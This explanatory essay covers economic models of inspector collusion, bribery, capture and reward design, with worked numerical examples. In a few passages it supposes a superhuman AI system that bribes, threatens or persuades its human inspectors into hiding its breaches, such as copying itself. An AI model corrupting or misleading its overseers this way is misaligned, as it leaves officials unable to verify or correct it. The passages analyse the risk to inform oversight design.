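# Collusion and capture of inspectors: bribery and persuasion in principal–supervisor–agent models

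## The three parties and the ways an inspector can be won over

Inspection, as economists model it, involves three parties. A principal wants to know something about a firm, a person or a machine that it cannot observe directly. It hires an inspector to gather the evidence. The inspected party usually knows the answer already and has an interest in what the inspector writes down. Work on collusion asks when the inspector and the inspected party will agree to deceive the principal, and how the principal can make such an agreement unprofitable. A neighbouring body of work, on regulatory capture, asks why public agencies sometimes come to serve the industries they supervise. (Economists generally call the inspector the "supervisor" and the inspected party the "agent".)

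In tax inspection, for example, the treasury is the principal, and the inspected party is a restaurant owner who keeps half his takings out of the books. The treasury sees only his tax return, while the inspector can visit, count the customers and compare the till rolls with the suppliers' invoices. Factory audits are similar. A clothing brand pays an auditor to visit a supplier and check whether it locks its fire exits or keeps people at work past the legal limit.

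Suppose the inspected party is an AI system far more capable than any person. It has agreed to certain terms, such as running only on approved machines and making no copies of itself, and a government employs a team to check that it complies. The inspectors read its logs, test it and question it, and they report to officials who understand the system even less than they do. No published paper seems to apply the three-party model to this hypothetical case, so any economic conclusions about it are extrapolated from work on people and firms.

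### Why a third party changes the problem

The standard theory of incentives has two parties, an owner and a worker. The owner cannot see how hard the worker tries, so he ties the worker's pay to output. The worker may still shirk, but he has nobody to collude with. Early models of supervision added a supervisor but left out collusion. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) describes a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz in which supervisors may be lazy but always report honestly what they find.

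The economist Jean Tirole dropped that assumption, and an example in his *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) shows why it matters. A production engineer takes a sample of the pieces a worker has made and counts the faulty ones. If the principal can see every payment, a flat wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because she gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can pay her secretly, he has a reason to bribe her. His pay falls with each fault she reports, so he would gladly give her part of what he saves if she reports fewer. Since her wage is the same whatever she reports, she loses none of it by accepting.

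Tirole's main reason for expecting an inspector to side with the inspected party rather than the principal is that the inspected party can more easily check whether she has kept her half of a bargain. A worker knows how hard he worked and often what the inspecting engineer saw. The principal has a hard time telling a loyal inspector who found nothing from a colluding one who says she found nothing. Tirole adds that people high in an organisation tend to move on sooner, which leaves the inspector with longer ties to those below her than to those above. There are exceptions. For example, police officers and judges deal with each other for years and with any one defendant only briefly, so the greater concern there is collusion between the officer and the judge.

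A side contract is a hidden agreement in which the inspected party gives the inspector something in exchange for a changed report. In the usual version, the inspector has found something and agrees to misreport it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a version in which the inspected party pays beforehand and the inspector stops looking, so there is no finding to hide.

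How much the inspected party will spend depends on its stake, G, which is what it gains if damaging evidence stays concealed. For the restaurant owner, G is the back tax plus penalties, say $60,000. Even if he spent all of it, the inspector would probably receive less than $60,000 in value. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, represent this loss with a single number, λ, and assume the firm has to spend $(1+λ) to give an official a benefit worth $1. They give several reasons for the loss. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, an official would rather have cash than the same sum spent on entertaining him, and favouring the firm may offend his sense of public service. They also include in λ the cost of organising, which is small for one firm and may be large for a scattered group of consumers.

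Transfer efficiency, k, is the value the inspector receives for each unit the inspected party spends. In Laffont and Tirole's notation, k = 1/(1+λ). If λ is 0.5, then k is two-thirds, and the owner's $60,000 can deliver at most $40,000 in benefit. In general, the most the inspected party can deliver is kG. To counter this, the principal can offer a reward, r, to an inspector who hands over damaging evidence. A contract is collusion-proof if no side contract would benefit both the inspector and the inspected party, and Laffont and Tirole's condition for this depends on how r compares with kG.

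It also matters whether the principal can verify what the inspector reports. Hard information is evidence that the principal can verify once someone shows it, so an inspector can hide it but cannot invent it. The restaurant's second set of books and the engineer's faulty pieces are both hard information. If the engineer has found five faulty pieces, she can show two and keep quiet about the rest, but if she claims six, the worker can challenge her to show the sixth. Laffont and Tirole also use hard information. In their model, the regulatory agency learns how efficient the firm is with some probability. An agency that has learned this can prove it to Congress or claim to have found nothing, while an agency that has learned nothing can only report that.

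Soft information is an inspector's judgement that the principal cannot verify. Examples are the auditor's opinion that the managers take fire safety seriously and an AI inspector's opinion that an odd pattern in the logs is harmless. An inspector can slant such a judgement in either direction, which also makes extortion possible: she can demand payment under threat of a false or exaggerated report.

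### Four routes to a false report

An inspector may file a false report for money, out of fear, out of friendship, or because she has come to believe it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, discusses overlapping categories under other names: revolving doors between agencies and firms, coercive pressure, and informational lobbying. The routes are worth distinguishing because they depend on different conditions, and a remedy for bribery may do nothing about persuasion.

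Bribery works only if the stake is large enough to cover the bribe and the inspector can be given something she wants without the principal seeing it, or at least being able to prove it. The two sides must also trust each other, because the restaurant owner cannot sue an inspector who takes his bribe and reports him anyway, and the inspector cannot sue an owner who promises to pay after the file is closed and then does not. Tirole thinks repeated dealings are the common means of enforcing such bargains, and that a sense of honour and social custom matter more when the relationship is short. Because cash is conspicuous, he expects most hidden transfers to take some other form. For example, a defence contractor can give a job to the official who used to oversee it and say that it hired him for his talent.

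A threat works only if the inspected party can inflict some harm, the inspector believes it would, and there is some doubt about whether the principal can protect her. It then uses fewer of the inspected party's resources than payment, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The harm may be quite mild. Workers, for example, can make a foreman's life miserable with complaints and stoppages. Laffont and Tirole list refraining from public criticism of an agency among an industry's means of influence, and a firm can also threaten to start criticising.

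Friendship and favours develop through repeated contact, and nobody has to propose a deal. Tirole draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and got a calmer workshop in return. An auditor who visits the same factory every spring and knows the manager's children may go easy on him without either of them thinking of it as a bargain. Such cases are hard to regulate by law. Laffont and Tirole mention a US Defense Department directive that permitted gratuities as part of a "customary exchange of social amenities between personal friends".

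Enough of this produces capture, an inspector's or regulator's steady tendency to serve the inspected party, whether or not anyone pays a bribe. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, which Philip Wallach quotes in his review of their book on capture, requires that this happen "consistently or repeatedly". Selling one report therefore makes a tax inspector corrupt but not captured.

The inspected party can also win over an inspector by argument, which requires no payment and can work on an honest inspector. For example, a factory manager tells an auditor that a padlocked door leads to a storeroom and that the real exit is round the corner. The auditor accepts this, and her report is wrong. This works only if the question leaves room for judgement, the inspected party knows more about it than the inspector does, and she misses the flaw in the argument. Hard evidence leaves less room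 for argument, but somebody must still decide what the evidence means. The principal can't simply forbid explanations, because they are often true and an auditor who refused to hear any would write worse reports. The problem is worse when the argument is too complex for the inspector to follow and she has to decide whether to trust it.

### From Stigler to the three-tier model

The suspicion that industries win over their regulators is much older than the models. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler made an economic argument that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from a state with the power to coerce: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products and in favour of complementary ones, and price-fixing. He argued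 that an industry that can get favours will often pass over cash, because newcomers would arrive to share it. He used this to explain the American oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive.

He also looked for signs of the industry's influence in the details of the rules. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

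Stigler put his thesis too strongly. An admiring fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, and Moss and Carpenter conclude from later empirical work that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". The article is now associated with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler explained why an industry would want favourable rules and how a small group can get them through a democratic process, but he did not model an official who must decide whether to pass on what they have found, which limits the article's use for studying inspection.

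Tirole (1986) put the inspector at the centre. He separated what people observe in their work from what they choose to report, and the rewards everyone can see from the hidden ones. He noted the same three tiers elsewhere: government, defence department and contractor; investor, broker and firm; restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter; and the economics profession, the PhD adviser and the student whom the adviser promotes on the job market. Mookherjee traces modern work on collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise to this paper. Tirole hoped that others would use such models to give the capture theory of regulation a proper foundation.

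Earlier economists had mostly treated the regulator as one body that served either the public or the industry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled the agency separately from its political overseer, Congress. The agency has the time, resources and expertise to study the firm. Congress sets the terms for the agency and the firm but has to rely on what the agency tells it. Both the firm and an organised group of consumers may pay the agency to keep particular facts from Congress.

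Congress in this model wants only to maximise social welfare. In their working paper, Laffont and Tirole call this "clearly an oversimplification", since lobbyists also try to influence legislators, but they defend it as a first step. The assumption matters for inspection generally because a principal who prefers not to hear bad news gains little from an incorruptible inspector.

### What a superhuman inspected party would strain

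These models describe foremen, contractors and utilities, and the models or the remedies people draw from them rely on some ordinary human limits. An AI system more capable than its inspectors might not have those limits.

Laffont and Tirole's model limits the firm's means to pay. The firm never spends more than its stake, and each dollar of benefit to the inspector costs it more than a dollar to deliver, so k, the benefit per dollar spent, is below one. An AI system's stake in concealing a breach could be far larger than a tax bill. It might also be able to offer things that take it little effort to produce but that the inspector values highly, such as a treatment plan for her sick child or a piece of software that would make her rich. If a few minutes of computing produce something she values at a year's salary, k is well above one, which a positive λ rules out. Threats might also take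 less effort. But a system that owns nothing and can reach its inspectors only over a recorded channel may be less able to bribe them than a restaurant owner with a cash till, however intelligent the system is.

A briber who approaches the wrong person may be refused and reported to the police. A human briber has to guess who is in debt, who resents her employer and what she would accept. A system that was much better at reading people would run less risk with each offer, so λ would fall. Laffont and Tirole's basic model already allows the briber to know what the inspector has found, so this skill is more of a problem for remedies that rely on keeping the briber unsure about the inspector he faces.

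The assumption that an expert can follow the inspected party's arguments looks weakest. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency either learns the truth about the firm or learns nothing. Once the agency knows the truth, the firm can pay it to keep quiet but cannot persuade it that the truth is otherwise. That is reasonable enough for a utility's costs, but much less so for a system whose conduct the inspectors only partly understand. The system might sincerely convince an inspector who holds the decisive log file that the file shows nothing. The file would then hardly count as hard information, because evidence is hard only if the principal can verify what it shows, and officials who understand the system less well than the inspector are unlikely to do that without her.

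## How a bribe suppresses a report, and the contract that prevents it

Bribery is simplest to analyse when the evidence is hard, meaning that an inspector can hide what she finds but cannot invent anything. Tirole's 1986 article models this case, and the model fits any job whose difficulty the employer cannot see. For example, a town might hire a contractor to dig a drainage trench. The value of the finished work is x = θ + e, where θ is the contractor's productivity (here, how easy the ground is to dig) and e is his effort. The town can measure the trench but cannot observe θ or e separately, so it cannot tell whether a short trench means that he worked hard in rocky ground or did little work in sand.

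The contractor learns what the ground is like before he decides how hard to work. The town sends an inspector to take soil samples, which may or may not prove what the ground is like, and the contractor knows whether they do. This gives four states of nature. The last column of the table ranks the contractor's net pay, which is his wage W minus the cost of his effort, g(e), under the contract the town would write if nobody could pay a bribe.

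| State | Ground | What the inspector can prove | Contractor's net pay without bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Middle |
| 2 | Rock | Nothing | Lowest |
| 3 | Sand | Nothing | Highest |
| 4 | Sand | Sand | Middle |

### Why a flat wage fails

If the town can see every payment, a flat wage keeps the inspector honest, as it did the production engineer. It is also the cheapest way to pay her, because she dislikes risk and the town would have to pay her more on average if her wage varied. Tirole points out that the town then knows as much as if it had done the inspecting itself.

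When the samples prove whether the ground is rock or sand, the town can ask for the efficient amount of effort, at which one more unit of work would burden the contractor as much as it would benefit the town. The town gives him the same net pay on proven rock as on proven sand, because he dislikes risk and the town does not mind bearing it.

When the samples don't prove whether the ground is sand or rock, a contractor on sand can save effort by digging only the short trench that the town expects on rock. To discourage this, the town pays him extra for a long trench. It also asks for less than the efficient effort on unproven rock, which reduces the effort a contractor on sand can save by pretending. His net pay is therefore highest on unproven sand and lowest on unproven rock.

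Suppose the ground is sand and the inspector can prove it (state 4). If she shows her samples, the contractor gets the middle rate. If she throws them away, the town cannot tell this job from one on unproven sand, and he gets the highest rate. He can therefore use part of the difference to bribe her, and her flat wage gives her no reason to refuse. On proven rock, he has no reason to bribe her to hide the proof, because it raises his pay.

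### How large the reward must be

The contractor and the inspector can divide money between themselves however they like, so what matters is their combined pay. To keep them honest on proven sand, the town must make sure that they get at least as much together when she shows the proof as when she hides it. Writing S for the inspector's pay and numbering the states as in the table, the condition is

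S₄ + W₄ − g(e₄) ≥ S₃ + W₃ − g(e₃).

This is a coalition constraint, and in the best contract the two sides are equal. The inspector's pay therefore rises, when she reveals high productivity, by exactly what the contractor loses:

S₄ − S₃ = [W₃ − g(e₃)] − [W₄ − g(e₄)].

With any smaller reward, the contractor could outbid the town and still come out ahead. A larger one would expose the inspector to more risk than necessary. (Side payments in this version lose nothing on the way, so k is one.)

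The town must satisfy two further coalition constraints. When the inspector has proof of rock, the inspector and contractor must not gain by hiding it. They don't, because the proof helps the contractor. When the ground is sand but the inspector has no proof, they must not gain by jointly pretending that it is rock. This limits how far the town can cut the inspector's pay in that case to fund the reward.

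The inspector thus tends to act as the contractor's advocate. She readily passes on evidence in his favour but must be paid to pass on evidence against him. If an employer sees many reports excusing poor results, the inspector may be honest and there may have been a lot of bad luck, or the employer may not be paying her to report evidence against the contractor.

### What the reward costs

The cost depends on the inspector's attitude to risk. Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the contractor and the inspector finds proof of sand on one job in ten. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average pay, the town can offer her 100 for the proof and cut her basic wage by 10. Her average pay is unchanged, so the town loses nothing to collusion. Tirole describes an extreme version in which the inspector bears all the risk and the principal receives a fixed income. He relates it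 to Alchian and Demsetz's older idea of a monitor as someone entitled to whatever the team earns after its costs.

At the opposite extreme, an infinitely risk-averse inspector cares only about the lowest pay she might receive. A reward she may never earn is worth nothing to her, so the town cannot cut her basic wage to finance it. The town does better to give the money to the contractor, who values it and will accept lower pay in other states in return. It goes back to paying the inspector a flat wage and pays the contractor the same on sand whether or not she has proof. She is then useful only for proving rock. Most inspectors presumably fall between the two extremes. For them, the town offers some reward and also narrows the gap between the contractor's pay on proven and unproven sand.

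The cost also depends on what the inspector observes. Tirole's inspector observes productivity. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, shows that if the inspector monitors effort instead and the report is hard information, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. One possible reason is that an employer can make a bonus depend on proof of hard work, so a worker who has earned the bonus wants the inspector to show that proof.

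### Why the principal can confine itself to contracts without bribes

By Tirole's equivalence principle, the town can achieve with a collusion-proof contract anything it can achieve by tolerating bribes, so it need not consider contracts that let some bribery happen. Suppose that under some contract the contractor pays the inspector 40 to keep quiet. He ends up with his wage less 40, and she ends up with hers plus 40. The town could have written those final amounts into the contract, and nobody would then need to pay a bribe.

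Laffont and Tirole prove a version of this for regulated firms in two steps. They first list conditions that final incomes must satisfy under any contract, with or without bribes. For example, nobody can end up worse off than if they had refused to take part, and the firm and the agency cannot jointly prefer to hide what they know. Among the outcomes that meet these conditions, welfare is highest when bribes are zero, because some of a bribe's value is lost on the way to the agency. They then show that an ordinary contract, with honest reports and no side payments, achieves this maximum.

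The principle describes the best contract and does not predict that bribery is rare. A town that misjudges the contractor's stake, or never thinks about bribery, will write a contract that invites it. The argument also requires that the town can base its own payments on whatever the bribe depends on, and it may be unable to when the information is soft. Che, Huang and Zhang (2018), in *Supervisory Efficiency, Collusion, and Contract Design*, study an inspector who oversees several agents, using soft information and signals that are sometimes wrong. They find conditions under which the principal gains by letting her collude, because the collusion helps correct the wrong signals. Even then, the principal should let her collude with only one of the agents.

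The town might also collude with the inspector against the contractor, hiding proof of rock to avoid paying him more. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the town would gain nothing from this. A contractor with high costs only has his costs covered, with or without proof, and the town gets less work out of him when the proof is missing. In Tirole's 1986 version, the contractor earns more on proven rock, so hiding the proof would save the town some money. But he would also work less efficiently, so the town would save less than he would lose, and he could pay the inspector more to reveal the proof than the town could pay to hide it. A coalition of principal and inspector therefore adds no constraint. This would change if the inspector could manufacture evidence against the contractor.

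### The condition r ≥ kG

In Tirole's model, the contractor and inspector sign before anyone has seen the ground, so the principal can offset the reward by lowering the basic wage. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm and the agency already have their information when Congress offers them terms, and neither will accept less than it could earn elsewhere. An agency that knows it has found nothing would refuse a lower basic wage, so the reward is a real cost to Congress, even though everyone in the model is risk-neutral.

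The firm's costs depend on its technology, which may be efficient or inefficient, and on its effort. If the agency proves that the technology is efficient, Congress pays the firm just enough to cover its costs and effort. Without that proof, an efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, and Congress has to leave it a surplus to stop it from doing so. That surplus is the firm's stake:

G = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ).

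Here ψ is the firm's cost of effort, e is the effort Congress asks of an inefficient firm when Congress has no proof, and Δ is the effort an efficient firm saves by having the better technology.

An agency that hides its proof gives up the reward, r, and the most the firm can deliver to make up for that loss is kG. The condition for a collusion-proof contract is therefore

r ≥ kG.

The trench example shows where the numbers might come from, using invented figures in thousands of dollars. Productivity is 100 on rock and 300 on sand, and effort e costs the contractor e²/800. On unproven rock, the town asks for work worth 400, which takes an effort of 300, and pays him exactly his cost of 112.5. On sand, he could deliver the same 400 with an effort of 100, at a cost of 12.5, and keep the remaining 100 of the payment. To get a full day's work from him on unproven sand, the town must therefore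 leave him a surplus of 100. The contractor loses this surplus if the inspector proves that the ground is sand, so G is 100.

If k is 0.6, he can deliver at most 60 in value to the inspector, so a reward of 60 is enough to stop him. Suppose that one site in three is sand and that samples prove the ground type at 30% of sites. Inspections then turn up proof of sand 10% of the time, so the expected reward is 6 per inspection.

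A town that is unsure about k should probably err toward a higher reward, because setting it too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. If the town sets the reward at 65 when 60 would do, it wastes 0.5 per inspection. If it sets the reward at 60 and k is really 0.7, the contractor can deliver a bribe worth 70 to the inspector, and the town may never see proof of sand.

It may also be wrong to treat k as fixed. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces the cost of side contracts to the inspector's risk aversion in Tirole's model, and concludes that this cost varies with the stake and the colluders' preferences. An estimate of k from small bribes may then be a poor guide to k for large ones, which matters if the inspected party has far more at stake than any contractor.

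### Paying, lowering the stake or doing without the report

The town can also reduce G, the contractor's potential gain, by asking for less effort on unproven rock. The published version of Laffont and Tirole (1991) treats this as organisations' main response to the threat of capture. The firm gets a weaker incentive scheme, closer to a contract that reimburses its costs.

The town could halve the stake by accepting work worth 300 instead of 400 on unproven rock and paying 50 for it. A contractor on sand could then deliver the 300 with no effort and keep the 50. The reward falls to 30 and the expected reward to 3. But the town now clears 250 instead of 287.5 on each job on unproven rock. Almost half of all jobs are of this kind, whereas the reward is due on only one in ten.

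A third option is not to use the inspector's evidence against the contractor, and to let the contractor keep his 100 even on proven sand. The table compares what the town gets under these options with what it would get from an inspector nobody could bribe. It assumes the town cares only about its own budget, and counts the lower surplus left to contractors on unproven sand as a saving.

| Response | Stake | Reward | Expected reward per inspection | Total cost per job |
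|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stake and pay the full reward | 100 | 60 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Trim the stake and pay a smaller reward | 87 | 52 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Halve the stake and the reward | 50 | 30 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Ignore proof of sand | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The town does best to pay most of the reward and trim the stake a little by reducing effort on unproven rock. It would choose an effort of 300 there if bribery were impossible, so a small reduction from that level does hardly any harm, and it lowers every reward. Each further cut does more harm than the last. If proof of sand turned up more often, or if k were higher, the town would pay more in rewards and would want to reduce effort further.

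Ignoring the evidence costs the town 10, or 8.9 if it also reduces the stake as far as is worthwhile. Paying the reward costs less, because the town otherwise gives up 100 each time to avoid paying 60. In this model, a reward of kG is cheaper than letting the contractor keep G whenever k is below one. If an inspected party could deliver benefits worth more than it spent, k would exceed one and the reward would cost more than the proof saves.

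The possibility of bribery also makes the contractor worse off. When the town reduces the stake, his surplus on unproven sand falls from 100 to 87, even though he pays no bribe and the contract leaves him no reason to offer one. Laffont and Tirole similarly conclude that an interest group's own power can hurt it.

They also consider refusing to deal with inefficient firms. An efficient firm then has nobody to imitate, so it earns no surplus and has no reason to bribe anyone. In their two-type model, the agency is no longer needed either. For the town, this policy would mean digging only in sand. It would save about 29 per job in surplus and rewards, but lose about 194 per job by giving up all the work on rock. The policy is more attractive when the inefficient jobs are worth little and when bribery is easier.

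Sometimes the principal can remove the stake with little loss. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a firm that serves two groups of customers, one of which costs more to serve. Only the firm and the customers know which. If prices followed costs, the expensive group would want to pay the firm to say that the other group was the expensive one. When the difference in cost is small, Congress, the principal in this example, does best to set one price for everybody, so that neither group has a reason to bribe the firm.

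In other cases, no reward will make the inspector report honestly. In his example of the engineer who counts a worker's faulty pieces, Tirole supposes that the principal can observe only that the pieces arrive. As before, only the pair's combined pay matters. If it falls when the engineer reports more faults, she and the worker will agree to report fewer, and if it rises, they have a reason to make more faulty pieces. The principal therefore cannot get information from her, however much it pays, and would not hire her. She becomes useful again only if the principal can itself observe some other measure of quality, as the town can with the length of the trench.

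### When others also want the evidence hidden

Others besides the inspected party may want to conceal a finding. Laffont and Tirole add a group of residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. When the agency proves that the firm is inefficient, Congress no longer has to worry about an efficient firm pretending to be inefficient, so it asks for more effort and more output, which causes more pollution. The firm has no reason to hide the proof, since it earns no surplus either way, but the residents would pay the agency to hide it. Congress therefore has to reward the agency for proof of inefficiency too.

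Congress also reduces the residents' stake by asking for less output when it has proof that the firm is inefficient and more when it has none, which brings the two levels closer together. But asking for more output when there is no proof increases what an efficient firm can gain by pretending to be inefficient. Better-organised environmentalists therefore increase the firm's profits, provided that Congress cannot do without its product.

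Customers who want more output and lower prices have no such influence in the model. With hard information, a bribe can buy only silence, and these customers gain when Congress is well informed. The same reasoning suggests that a principal deciding where to offer rewards should ask who would lose if each possible finding came out. The inspected party is the obvious candidate, but a finding that clears it may be unwelcome to someone else.

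### Paying the inspector not to look

Laffont and Tirole take the inspector's chance of finding proof as given. Bac and Kucuksenel let the contractor pay her in advance not to take samples. They also make inspection costly for her, so she has a reason to skip it even without a bribe.

Preventing such an agreement can take a larger reward, as the trench example shows. If the inspector skips the job, she gives up an expected reward of 6. The contractor avoids an expected loss of 10 (a 10% chance of losing 100) and can deliver up to 6 in value to her in return. That would only replace her lost reward, but she also saves the trouble of inspecting. If this is worth 1 to her, they can both gain from the agreement. To prevent it, the expected reward must rise from 6 to 7, so the reward itself must rise from 60 to 70. In general, if avoiding an inspection is worth c to her and an inspection finds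 damaging evidence with probability p, then r must be at least kG + c/p.

This calculation agrees with Bac and Kucuksenel's fuller model, in which the principal prevents agreements made in advance by widening the gap between the inspector's pay for productivity evidence and her pay for an empty report. They also find that the principal can ignore such agreements when inspection is likely to produce information at a low cost.

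One possible explanation is that some evidence helps the contractor. In Tirole's version, he earns more on proven rock than on unproven rock, so if he paid the inspector to stay away, he would also lose the proof that gets him the better rate. Suppose such proof turns up in 20% of inspections and is worth 10 to him each time. Inspection then costs him only 8 on average, and he can deliver at most 4.8 to stop it. The ordinary reward of 60 is enough as long as an inspection costs the inspector no more than 1.2.

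At a reward of 70, the contractor can't afford to suppress the evidence after an inspection either, since that would take more than the 60 he can deliver. So the principal can ignore either the agreements made before an inspection or those made after it, depending on the parameters, as Bac and Kucuksenel state in an earlier version of their paper. Açıkgöz (2018), in *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard*, applies the idea to an inspector who monitors effort or output.

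Agreements made in advance may be harder to detect because they leave the inspector's file empty, as an honest inspection that found nothing would. The town could check whether she takes the samples, but it would have to pay someone to do so.

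## Paying and punishing inspectors

The principal can outbid a bribe by rewarding the inspector for each damaging finding. It can also pay her a high salary and dismiss her if it catches her taking bribes. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) is the standard source for the second approach.

### Well-paid jobs and posted bonds

Suppose an inspector earns w, could earn v elsewhere and can take a bribe worth b. The principal detects the bribe with probability p. As Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the model, she falls back on v if the principal catches her and keeps both her wage and the bribe if it doesn't. She stays honest if

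w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b),

which means that her premium over outside pay must be at least

w − v = b(1 − p)/p.

Suppose a bribe is worth $60,000. If the town catches half of all bribes, a wage premium of $60,000 is enough to deter the inspector. If it catches one in ten, the premium must be $540,000, and if it catches none, no wage is high enough. The premium need not be paid in a single year, because the inspector stands to lose everything that dismissal would take from her, including later wages and, as Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014) note in *Corruption Dynamics the Golden Goose Effect*, a pension.

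The town pays the premium to every inspector, including those who never find sand, whereas it pays a reward only for proof. But the premium does not depend on what an inspector reports, so it gives her no reason to invent a finding.

Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the premium by selling the job. An inspector who pays an entry fee equal to the premium earns only the market wage overall, but still has the full premium to lose. In principle, the town could then save on audits by raising the fee. Olken explains that it shouldn't go far in this direction because a state that has collected large fees is tempted to dismiss people without cause. The fees also become unrealistically large. At a detection rate of 1%, the fee for a job that offers one bribe of 60 is 5,940, or nearly $6 million.

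The probability p is the chance that a bribe leads to punishment, which can be much lower than the chance of an audit. Olken raised the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100% for some Indonesian villages that were building roads. Engineers then dug core samples to compare what each village had spent with what it had reported. Missing spending fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly for poor record-keeping, which would hardly support a prosecution. Village officials' relatives also became more likely to get paid work on the audited projects. Olken and Pande (2012) find in their survey, *Corruption in Developing Countries*, that officials respond to incentives but that a policy's effect often fades as they find ways round it.

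Evidence on whether higher wages reduce corruption is mixed. Wadho (2012), in *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, cites two cross-country studies that found no clear effect and a third, by Van Rijckeghem and Weder, that found one. They estimate that nearly eliminating corruption through pay alone would require civil-service wages of two to eight times the manufacturing wage.

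Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) may have found the reason for the conflicting results. They compared the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies before and during a crackdown that began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15% while monitoring was most intense, then rose to about 10% below their original level as it eased. Procurement officers' pay had a statistically significant association with prices only in the second phase, when a 10% higher wage relative to outside pay went with prices about 2.5% lower. This fits the formula, because officials behave whatever they earn when detection is nearly certain, and no affordable premium is large enough when it is very unlikely.

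Officials do seem to weigh what they would lose if caught, which can include future theft as well as honest wages. In an Indian public-works programme, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that officials stole less from one kind of project when another kind offered more to steal. Local officials who expected to steal more later had a reason to be careful now.

### Wages so low that only the corrupt apply

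A government may also accept some bribery in order to pay inspectors less. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) compare three wages for tax inspectors: an efficiency wage, high enough to deter bribery; a reservation wage, equal to what inspectors could earn elsewhere; and a capitulation wage, below the reservation wage, at which only dishonest people take the job. At the reservation wage, honest inspectors stay honest and the others take bribes. At the capitulation wage, every inspector is dishonest, and in the model the only revenue comes from the cases that monitors catch.

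In an invented example where capitulation pays, each inspector handles taxpayers who owe 100. An inspector could earn 30 elsewhere, a dishonest one can collect a bribe of 50, and monitors catch one bribe in five and recover the tax. Keeping an inspector honest therefore requires a wage 200 above outside pay.

| Policy | Wage | Net revenue if half the inspectors are honest | Net revenue if one in five is honest |
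|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency wage | 230 | −130 | −130 |
| Reservation wage | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Capitulation wage | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The government does best to pay the market wage if half the inspectors are honest, and nothing if only a fifth are. Wadho lets the government choose how closely to monitor, and finds that capitulation, or paying below the market wage and accepting bribery, is best when monitoring is expensive. He opens with a Pakistani tax inspector who was expected to find about 6,000 rupees a month for petrol, paper and postage on official business. The inspector asked whether he would be mad to pay it out of his own pocket.

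A treasury can tolerate such inspectors because it wants revenue, and it still collects some from honest taxpayers and from the cases it catches. But a clothing brand that wants to know whether a factory locks its fire exits learns almost nothing from auditors who will all sell a clean report.

### Rewards, fines and how hard the inspector looks

Rewards work with fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, consider an officer who has caught an offender. Suppose the state detects a bribe with probability q and fines the offender F₁ and the officer F₂. The two can gain from a bribe only if the offender's stake exceeds what they lose by it, so the officer stays honest if

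r ≥ G − q(F₁ + F₂).

If k is one, the stake is $10,000, each fine is $10,000 and the detection rate is 10%, then a reward of $8,000 is enough.

An inspector who expects bribes has a reason to look hard for violations, since she can be bribed only to hide those she finds. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and chooses how hard to work. They find that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. One possible reason is that the penalty makes a discovery worth less to her, so she inspects less and the factory pollutes more. They nevertheless conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate her and that society should eliminate them. To keep her honest, reporting a violation must, as usual, pay her more than hiding it, but here the reward must also replace bribes as her reason to look for violations.

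Rewards can also distort effort. Polinsky and Shavell compare officers competing for rewards to fishermen on a common fishing ground, because each ignores that his catch leaves less for the others. An officer may also neglect work that earns him no reward, such as passing information to a colleague who would get the credit. Polinsky and Shavell think these drawbacks, together with the risk that officers bear and the problem of false accusation, help explain why states make little use of such rewards.

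### When a reward pays for lies

So far the inspector could hide evidence but not invent it. If she can invent it, she could fill a sample bag from somebody's sandpit when the site is rocky and collect the town's reward of 60 for proof of sand. A contractor who is free to walk away would then do so, and the town would lose its trench as well as the reward. A restaurant owner falsely accused of tax fraud can't walk away, so he has a reason to pay an inspector who threatens to accuse him.

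Polinsky and Shavell call such a false report framing. Extortion works only if the threat to frame someone is credible, meaning that the officer would gain by carrying it out. If the state detects framing with probability q, takes back the reward and fines her F, framing pays when

r > qF/(1 − q).

At a detection rate of one in ten, the town needs a penalty of 540 to keep a reward of 60 from encouraging inspectors to fabricate proof. It would need the same penalty to deter a bribe of 60 with no reward at all. A smaller reward lets the town use a smaller penalty. If the town is equally likely to detect either offence, it can set a reward of about 28 and a penalty of about 256. An inspector with real proof then gets 28 for reporting it, and a bribe of 60 is worth the same to her once she allows for the risk of the penalty. If she has no proof, fabricating some brings her nothing on average.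 The penalty can be a fine or the loss of a well-paid job, so a high wage and a modest reward can deter both offences with less than half the penalty required with either the full reward or none.

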